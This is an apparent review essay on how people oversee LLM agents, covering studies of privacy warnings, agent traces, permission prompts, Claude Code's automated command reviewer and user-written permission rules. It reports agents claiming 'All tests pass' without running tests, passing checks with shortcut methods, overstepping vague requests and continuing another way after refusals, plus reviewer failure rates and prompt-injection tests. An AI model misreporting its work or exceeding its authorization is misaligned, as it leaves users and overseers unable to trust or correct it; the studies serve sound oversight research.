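An agent could also have its user check only the messages that matter. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people. Unlike in the earlier study, participants supplied real secrets they would not want colleagues or relatives to know, such as a medical appointment or a debt. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives.

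One group had to approve or edit each of the agent's five messages, and a second group could only watch. For a third group, an automated reviewer running on GPT-4o checked each message, and the agent stopped to ask only when the reviewer found something sensitive. The researchers call this "risk-contingent autonomy". All three groups got warnings about sensitive content, so the groups differed in when the agent stopped.

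The researchers also varied how much information the agent had. The table covers the 150 people whose agent had access to everything they had provided. In every case, the agent put at least one secret into a message.

| | Agent always asked (50 people) | Agent asked about detected risks (50) | Agent never asked (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said afterwards that the messages contained sensitive information | 31 | 34 | 29 |
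| Of those, removed at least one sensitive detail | 30 | 28 | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking people only about detected risks helps them identify disclosures. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference from always asking is three people in 50 and the effect was not significant in their own statistical model. Perceived control did rise significantly (estimated effect 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84), even though people asked only about detected risks had fewer chances to intervene than those who approved every message.

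Actual protection did not improve. Among people who noticed something sensitive, 28 removed a detail when the agent asked selectively, and 30 did when it always asked. In the selective group, the reviewer also missed 24 messages containing secrets, which the agent sent without asking. This affected 21 of the 50 people. The true failure rate may be higher, because the researchers replaced 11 participants for whom the reviewer missed a disclosure and who never received a correct warning.

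People often didn't take in even correct warnings. All 50 people in the selective group received at least one correct warning, yet 16 said afterwards that the agent's messages had contained nothing sensitive. Their secrets were real, so the invented data in the earlier study cannot fully explain why people missed disclosures there.

Selective prompts may still be the better design over a longer period. The main argument against asking every time is that people tire of approving messages, and five messages are too few for that to happen. Newer models would also miss fewer disclosures, though they would raise more false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues reran the check on all 2,250 messages from the experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 95.0% of disclosures with 27 false alarms and GPT-5.5 caught 98.1% with 106, compared with 83.8% and 3 for GPT-4o.

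### Does delegation change what people will share?

An automated reviewer has to decide what counts as sensitive, and people may judge that differently when an agent sends the message. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 people nine versions of the same disclosure, from a vague remark about an unnamed friend to a full account with her name. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about, and marked each version as acceptable or not. In half of the conditions a person sent the message, and in the other half an AI assistant sent it automatically.

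Having an assistant send the message had no significant overall effect on how much people accepted, but it made them more cautious about identifying details. When people imagined sending news about themselves, including their name made no significant difference if they sent the message personally, but they were less willing to include it if an assistant did. This is a little odd, since a message from someone's own account usually identifies them anyway. People may have been reacting to the idea of an assistant using their name as much as to the information.

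People also agreed with each other less when an assistant sent the message instead of a person. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.31 among senders and from 0.51 to 0.35 among recipients. A reviewer trained on what most people accept would therefore fit individual users less well, at least for messages like these. In the study of 300 people, 64 highlighted harmful details that the researchers had not listed.

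In the comparison, the assistant always sent the message automatically, so Guo and colleagues cannot tell whether people distrusted the assistant or objected to losing the chance to check the message. If they objected to losing that chance, Joan's limits might return to normal once she had a preview.

Their participants did make fine distinctions, accepting some versions of a disclosure and rejecting others in 72% of cases. But the researchers had highlighted the details and names and told people to judge by those, which an ordinary preview does not do. An agent could give similar help by asking about a fact before showing the finished message, for example "Tell your mother about the financial projections?" The user would then decide what to share before a well-written paragraph could distract her. Each question would take some of her attention, though, and the agent would still have to work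 out which facts to ask about.

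## Reading an agent's record to find its mistakes

A preview lets Joan check one message before it goes out. For a longer task, such as comparing ticket prices for a family holiday, she is more likely to leave the agent working and come back for the answer. If she doubts the answer, she can look through the agent's record, or trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes this way, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser.

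### What people missed in the full trace

Magentic-UI shows its trace in two panels. One contains the task, the plan, a description of each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other shows the agent's browser live and keeps screenshots from the run. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, it adds a final answer and a summary of what it did.

Participants in the first study knew about agents but had never used this one. They ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might, and could correct the agent at any time. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons.

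| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The agent writes the log's text, so the text can repeat the agent's mistakes. The browser window on the same screen was better evidence.

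Most of the wrong recipe lists, however, were wrong because the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the heading was visible. This mistake is hard to spot in a list of actions because the list shows only what the agent did.

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was long-winded, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Many focused on the final answer and looked further only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

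An agent's log can be long, and most of it is irrelevant to the answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which a team of five agents worked out which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that a person needed only about a quarter of the steps to check the result.

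### An assumption in the price of a ticket

Even a patient reader could have gone wrong on the aquarium task. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year. If the two-year-old gets in free, the calculation is:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − cost of the passes

Suppose day tickets cost $40 for an adult and $30 for a child, and the passes cost $250. The family saves 4 × $110 − $250 = $190. If local residents pay $30 and $20, a local family saves 4 × $80 − $250 = $70. Both calculations are correct, but the agent can't determine which one applies without information about where the family lives.

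Magentic-UI assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Of the three people who realised this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

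The agent's assumption about residency seems to have come from the layout of the website. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box for resident prices, and the agent did not tick it. The Seattle Children's Museum listed all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed there that the family was local. Neither assumption produces an odd-looking step in the trace. Joan could quickly correct the aquarium assumption if the answer included the line "assumes you live outside Washington State", but without it she would have to think of checking residency herself.

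### Three shorter versions

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote three kinds of summary by hand and linked each to marked-up screenshots. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation version justified the answer in a short text, and clicking an underlined phrase opened the evidence for it. A specification gave a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers and could still open the full trace.

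| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The participants' explanations are more informative than the scores. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

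A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement. For the aquarium task, it might show "open the website, find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, compare". That plan is good, but an agent can follow it and still get the wrong answer, as this one did when it read the wrong price in one of the steps. The full trace includes that detail, but few people will read far enough to find it, and a summary of the steps leaves it out.

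Leaving out the agent's process entirely doesn't solve the problem, because people also use the process to find errors. Participants with the specification sometimes felt lost, and they went back to the original trace more often than with the other summaries. Some still valued the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find. One participant ranked it first for that reason, and said the other summaries made the results seem more certain than they were.

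Research suggests that plausible explanations are also persuasive in chatbots' written reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more answers as correct when they saw the model's reasoning, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted after reading a reasoning trace were wrong. That figure depends on how many wrong answers the test contained, but the explanation formats can still be compared, and people were misled least when they saw points both for and against an answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when its reasoning was flawed.

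### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The final design put the specification beside the full trace and linked the two. When a user selected a requirement, the interface scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. A symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement or contradicted it, or whether this was unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and one much like the original for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

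The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
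| Share of all judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, a count worked out from the published averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people using the original one wrongly rejected two correct answers.

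The confidence ratings are more troubling. With the original interface, people's confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so low confidence was some guide to which answers needed another look. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The symbols may be partly responsible. The researchers filled them in by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. A finished product could have a separate model check each requirement against the web page. That might remove some false ticks, but that model would also make mistakes.

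Twelve people are enough to show that experienced users can miss errors with the evidence in front of them, and to learn how they explain their decisions, but too few to rule out an effect of the new interface on accuracy. The interval for that effect runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Even the improvement in speed could be due to chance. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people.

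Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested HANSEL on 14 people. HANSEL picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and opens working copies of them, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. With HANSEL, people who got the right answer took an average of 130 seconds instead of 168, and average confidence over all tasks rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, participants supplied the right answer in 17 of 28 cases without HANSEL and 19 of 28 with it.

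Both teams told people to check the answers, and the agent was wrong half the time in both tests. Joan has less reason to look closely at an agent that is nearly always right. For this reason, Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee.

### When the agent writes its own report

Someone in a hurry may read only the agent's closing message instead of the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs of thousands of real coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions and a summary has to be short, so leaving most of them out is not in itself a fault.

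When an agent followed its plan, its message resembled what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead. The measure of resemblance is coarse, since it sorts every action into six types such as reading and writing. Still, this tendency would make messages least reliable when an agent has departed from its plan, which is when users most need them.

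One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. A developer who does this could accept untested code because of that message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface mark any outcome the agent claims but, according to the log, never checked. If Joan's agent told her that the hotel had confirmed a late arrival, a mark could warn her that the agent had never received a reply.

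### A right answer from one fly

An agent can also reach the right answer by a bad method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to walk at close to average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed.

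The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. The project's lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

In another task, the agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher quickly checked the work by plotting the movements of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check didn't require him to read a log, but it can miss errors. For example, Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks plausible.

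These were specialists with time to investigate, and they knew what a walking fly should look like. Joan could use similar checks where she knows enough, such as checking a hotel's location on a map instead of reading how the agent chose it. Passi and Singh also recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Magentic-UI's new interface and HANSEL both offered a similar feature, but neither clearly helped people catch more errors.

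### When the user's standard changes

Better agents should miscount fewer carts and skip fewer recipes. People will still need to review some of their work, because they will settle some requirements only after seeing a result, as they did in the spreadsheet study. In the first Magentic-UI study, only one of the five recipe lists that the researchers did not mark wrong was strictly correct. Three were reasonable, but the agent had reached them by an unexpected route. The last had only five of the six recipes, which the participant noticed but thought was "probably good enough".

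Other participants changed the task once they saw results. Some added dishes after reading the menu, and others asked for a different format. A benchmark with one correct answer would count some of these results as failures and could pass others that the user no longer wanted.

An agent could avoid some of this by asking questions. It could ask Joan once where she lives and remember the answer. Participants liked such questions, especially when the agent grouped them into one interruption. But many choices come up only during the work, too many for the agent to ask about each one. The agent could instead give Joan a short list of its assumptions at the end, where she could review choices such as whether to use the weekend price.

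She would also need a way to act on that list. In the final test, three participants disagreed with assumptions the agent had made but could not change them in the interface. People in the first study had already asked for a similar feature that would let them go back to the step that went wrong, correct it, and have the agent continue from there.

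## Approving an agent's commands one at a time

Coding agents usually ask for approval before they act, because a review at the end comes too late if the agent has already deleted files. To run tests or clear out a folder, an agent writes a command, a line of text that the computer carries out, and the developer allows or denies it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic then made an automated reviewer the default on most paid plans and published a large experiment in support of the change.

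### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was about.

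People refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
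| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the reviewer approved it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands. This would have added only six catches, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and people would have had to answer every prompt.

The gain is so small partly because the testers were less likely to catch the commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's decisions, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some of these commands may have looked harmless to both.

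This result holds only for these commands and testers. A second check helps most when it draws on knowledge that the first one lacks, and people working in someone else's test environment had little such knowledge. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database called "test-2". A reviewer could reasonably think that routine, while the developer knows that a colleague keeps the only copy of some customer records there. The commands in the study were also obviously dangerous, which suits a reviewer built to look for danger. If the commands had been wrong only because they weren't what the user wanted, people alone might have caught many more than six.

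Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent is worth more to its customers if they can leave it running. Its article does not list the commands, and it is unclear how much the testers knew about coding agents. Willison (2026), a developer, responds to the article in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. It is hard to imagine a bias large enough to reverse a result of 800 against 6, but the 13.6% is a much less reliable estimate of how developers behave when their own work is at risk.

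### Fatigue is only part of the explanation

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the research on habituation to security warnings. But people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented among the late results, which could explain some of the decline. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

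People missed about 83% of the commands before they had seen many prompts. Some may already have had a habit of approving prompts from using other software. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to files that weren't theirs. The study can't separate these explanations.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they were slightly able to tell harmful commands from safe ones. If they refused safe commands as often as harmful ones, 13.6% of the time, their d′ would be zero and the 143 catches would be due to chance.

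People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. But the players knew they were being tested, and roughly 34% of the commands were threats, whereas a developer at work may go weeks without seeing a threat. The time limit, however, probably made players miss more, so the game is a poor guide to how many threats people catch in ordinary use.

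It is more useful for showing how vigilance leads people to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time, and a developer who blocked routine commands that often would soon find the agent useless.

Players in the game also used little of the information on the screen. They approved the most-missed command 64.7% of the time. It ran a script with a harmless-sounding name, but a log just above the prompt displayed the script's contents, including that it sent data to an outside address. Players split almost evenly on another command, which displayed a personal settings file. That command has no single right answer, because only some developers keep passwords in the file.

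Software practitioners describe similar shortcuts in their own work. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests all seemed similar.

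Many of them try to save their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. This is reasonable if dangerous requests look dangerous at a glance, but the script with the harmless name would have passed. The figures are also self-reported by volunteers, and people who skim may not remember what they skimmed.

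### Why people reject plans and approve commands

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some commands automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Experienced users seem to avoid prompts more often. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times.

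Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without thinking. The rate could also be high because most commands are safe, which the company accepts. As with Joan's month of prompts, nobody can tell from the approval rate alone how many harmful actions people catch. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention because the right answer there was known.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent. A plan comes before the work starts, is written in ordinary language, and deals with what the user wants built, whereas a prompt to approve a command interrupts the work with a line of code, possibly hundreds of times a day. People may well read the plans but click through the prompts.

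But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a wrong design choice or a missing feature. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for another. The 39% suggests that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Researchers could test this by putting the same dangerous action in a plan for half of the participants and in a permission prompt for the other half.

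Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

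This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since users chose which mode to work in. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result also depends on what gets a session flagged. If a blocked command is enough to flag one, the automated group will contain many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which alone will lower its percentage. The manual approval group also includes people with very broad standing rules, who may never have seen a prompt for the harmful action.

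### How the automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent take some actions without review, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). These include actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user's narrower standing rules allow. The agent can also edit files in the project folder without review, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can reverse an edit. A separate model reviews everything else, including most commands and any contact with outside services.

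That model first gives a quick verdict, leaning towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, it reasons through the case and decides again. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick verdict would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second verdict reduced this to 0.4%.

The reviewer sees what the user typed and what the agent proposes to do. It does not see the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor text that a stranger has planted in a web page can persuade it to approve something. But the reviewer also lacks some of the facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4812, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

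When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task and not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it stops. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To carry out one of these, the user would have to leave the automated mode or run the command herself.

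Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. The company wrote at the time that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression".

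The reviewer also has to deal with attackers who plant instructions for the agent to find. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the reviewer on. But without the reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models on average, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the reviewer's effect.

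### Requests that leave out the limits

The reviewer's trouble with permission matters most when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called AmPermBench from 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete old files and code branches. In some requests the user names the exact job, while in others the user remarks that a stale job "could use attention" and there are similar jobs next to it that the agent should leave alone.

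Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the unsafe ones went ahead. More than a third of the 253 were edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer does not check. The reviewer allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. This gives a d′ just below zero, so the reviewer did not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones on these requests. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

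*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the April test in November, giving the same requests to newer versions of Claude Code and to two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. During the tasks, the three agents' automated reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the unauthorized actions. Stronger reviewer models did not reliably help.

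The researchers found that 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One user, for instance, asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the user had never said so. The high failure rates on AmPermBench therefore partly measure how much the requests left out.

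When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and had each reviewer judge the same recorded actions again, the results changed dramatically.

| | Unauthorized actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

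Claude Code's reviewer wrongly approved 67% of the actions, compared with 54% of the same actions during the tasks. On three separate passes, it wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. A developer who sees it block an action therefore cannot assume it will block that action again.

Some errors remained even with the limits stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 unauthorized actions as poorly authorized, yet it approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged them small or reversible. A user who has said "only my files" would probably not accept that reasoning.

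The clearer requests also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three agents repeated the full set of tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorized action in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they left nothing out, and few users would write requests that complete. Without such limits, agents tend to guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on vague requests with approval switched off in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it touched the wrong thing or did more than it should have.

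In a request like the one about experiment files, the user knows whose files she meant, so she could catch the mistake if the prompt named the files' owner and she read it. None of these tests included human reviewers, so they can't show how often people would catch such mistakes. Results from the 1,053 testers suggest that many people would not read the prompt closely enough, but those testers were not looking at their own colleagues' files.

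### After the prompts stop

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the new default took effect on 14 August 2026. A later release extended it to every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that automated review would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Many people who use those apps have never typed a command, and the company notes that its published data apply only to Claude Code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares prompts, automated review and users' own rules in an experiment with 113 people supervising a simulated day of agent actions. The actions that matter to Joan are emails and payments. A reviewer may be very good at recognising a command that wipes a disk and still not know that she would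 mind her landlord knowing about a medical appointment.

She can still interrupt the agent. In the practitioner survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, which suggests that some people replace step-by-step approval with interruption. But interrupting works only while someone is watching, and even then a deletion can finish before they reach the stop button.

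She can also check afterwards, as 52.3% of the practitioners said they do. For that she needs a good record, and 57.9% of the practitioners wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done. While the agent was still asking for permission, users could roughly follow its work from the prompts. One interviewee found individual permission messages easy to understand, but was no longer sure what the agent was doing once it stopped asking.

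For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. A user can switch back to manual approval at any time, but must recognise beforehand that the task is risky. In several incidents Anthropic logged, the danger came from how the agent handled an ordinary request. An employee who asked for read-only access to billing data, for example, would have had no reason to expect the agent to try for full administrative control, an attempt the reviewer blocked.

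The prompts that come back after repeated blocks deserve far more attention than the old ones did. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the reviewer catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones, the rates from two separate Anthropic tests. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 89 harmful ones and about 400 safe ones. Almost one blocked action in five would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A prompt about a blocked action is therefore much more likely to be a real warning, and because such prompts are rare, people have less chance to get used to them. But if the prompt looks exactly like the hundreds that a user approved before August, she may treat it the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this.

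Most blocked actions never reach the user, because the agent finds another way to do the task, which is often what the user would want. But one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who was using Codex with manual approval, refused several requests and found that the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone may refuse a request to open a password file because they object to that one file, or because they don't want the agent to use their passwords at all. A Deny button doesn't record which reason applies, and a user who never saw the request has had no chance to explain.

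## Setting rules in advance, or letting software learn them

A standing rule can forbid a whole approach, so a person doesn't have to press Deny at each attempt. Joan, for example, can tell her agent never to read her private messages. In August 2026, Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether such rules protect people better than prompts do. People who wrote rules stopped less overreach than people who had none.

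### A day with 18 actions

Yan recruited American adults, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 people. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study and supervised an agent through a simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The agent had 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. A plain description of each action gave the data, recipient or amount involved.

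One group had to allow or deny every action. For the second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and asked the user about the rest. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

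| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated reviewer (44) | Own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the action and the order of events, people with rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

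The people who had to approve every action were fairly good at it. They refused only about 6% of the required actions and had a d′ of about 1.8, whereas the 1,053 professional testers caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. But more than a third of the actions in this simulated day were overreach, far more than Joan is likely to see, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the percentages.

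### One lounge pass under three designs

In the evening, the agent proposed to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. For people who were asked to approve every action, this was one of the last three prompts of the day, and 11 of 34 (32%) allowed it. In the group with an automated reviewer, the reviewer passed the decision to the user, and 17 of 44 people (39%) allowed the purchase.

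In the group with rules, 31 of 35 people had chosen "ask" for spending money, so the agent asked them about the purchase. Of those 31, 19 (61%) allowed it. The other four people in the group had chosen "allow" or "never", so they saw no prompt.

"Ask" was a sensible choice for spending, because "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. The only two actions involving private information were both overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without getting in the way of the day's tasks. People could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and 23 chose "ask" while only 10 chose "never".

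Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules. These sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to users, who approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

Some of the decisive rules were also too broad. Six people chose something other than "ask" for deletion, and the published totals imply that five of them chose "allow". They may have been thinking of junk mail, which the agent moved to the trash, but the same rule let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

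### Why did people with rules approve more?

If people with rules had refused each kind of request as often as people who were asked to approve every action, they would have stopped about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as that group. Almost all of the difference between the two groups therefore came from how people answered the prompts. For each of the seven actions, people with rules were the most likely to approve.

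Yan's design cannot show why. Selection may be part of the reason, because people who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so those prompts went to people who were more relaxed about it. But selection cannot explain the overall result, since the 39.6% includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. People with rules don't seem to have rushed either, since they took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight for people who approved everything.

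Perhaps the prompts reassured them. Someone who has told an agent to ask before spending money may take a prompt as a sign that the agent is following her instructions, and think less about whether she wants the lounge pass. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same prompts and telling only half the participants that the prompts come from their own rules.

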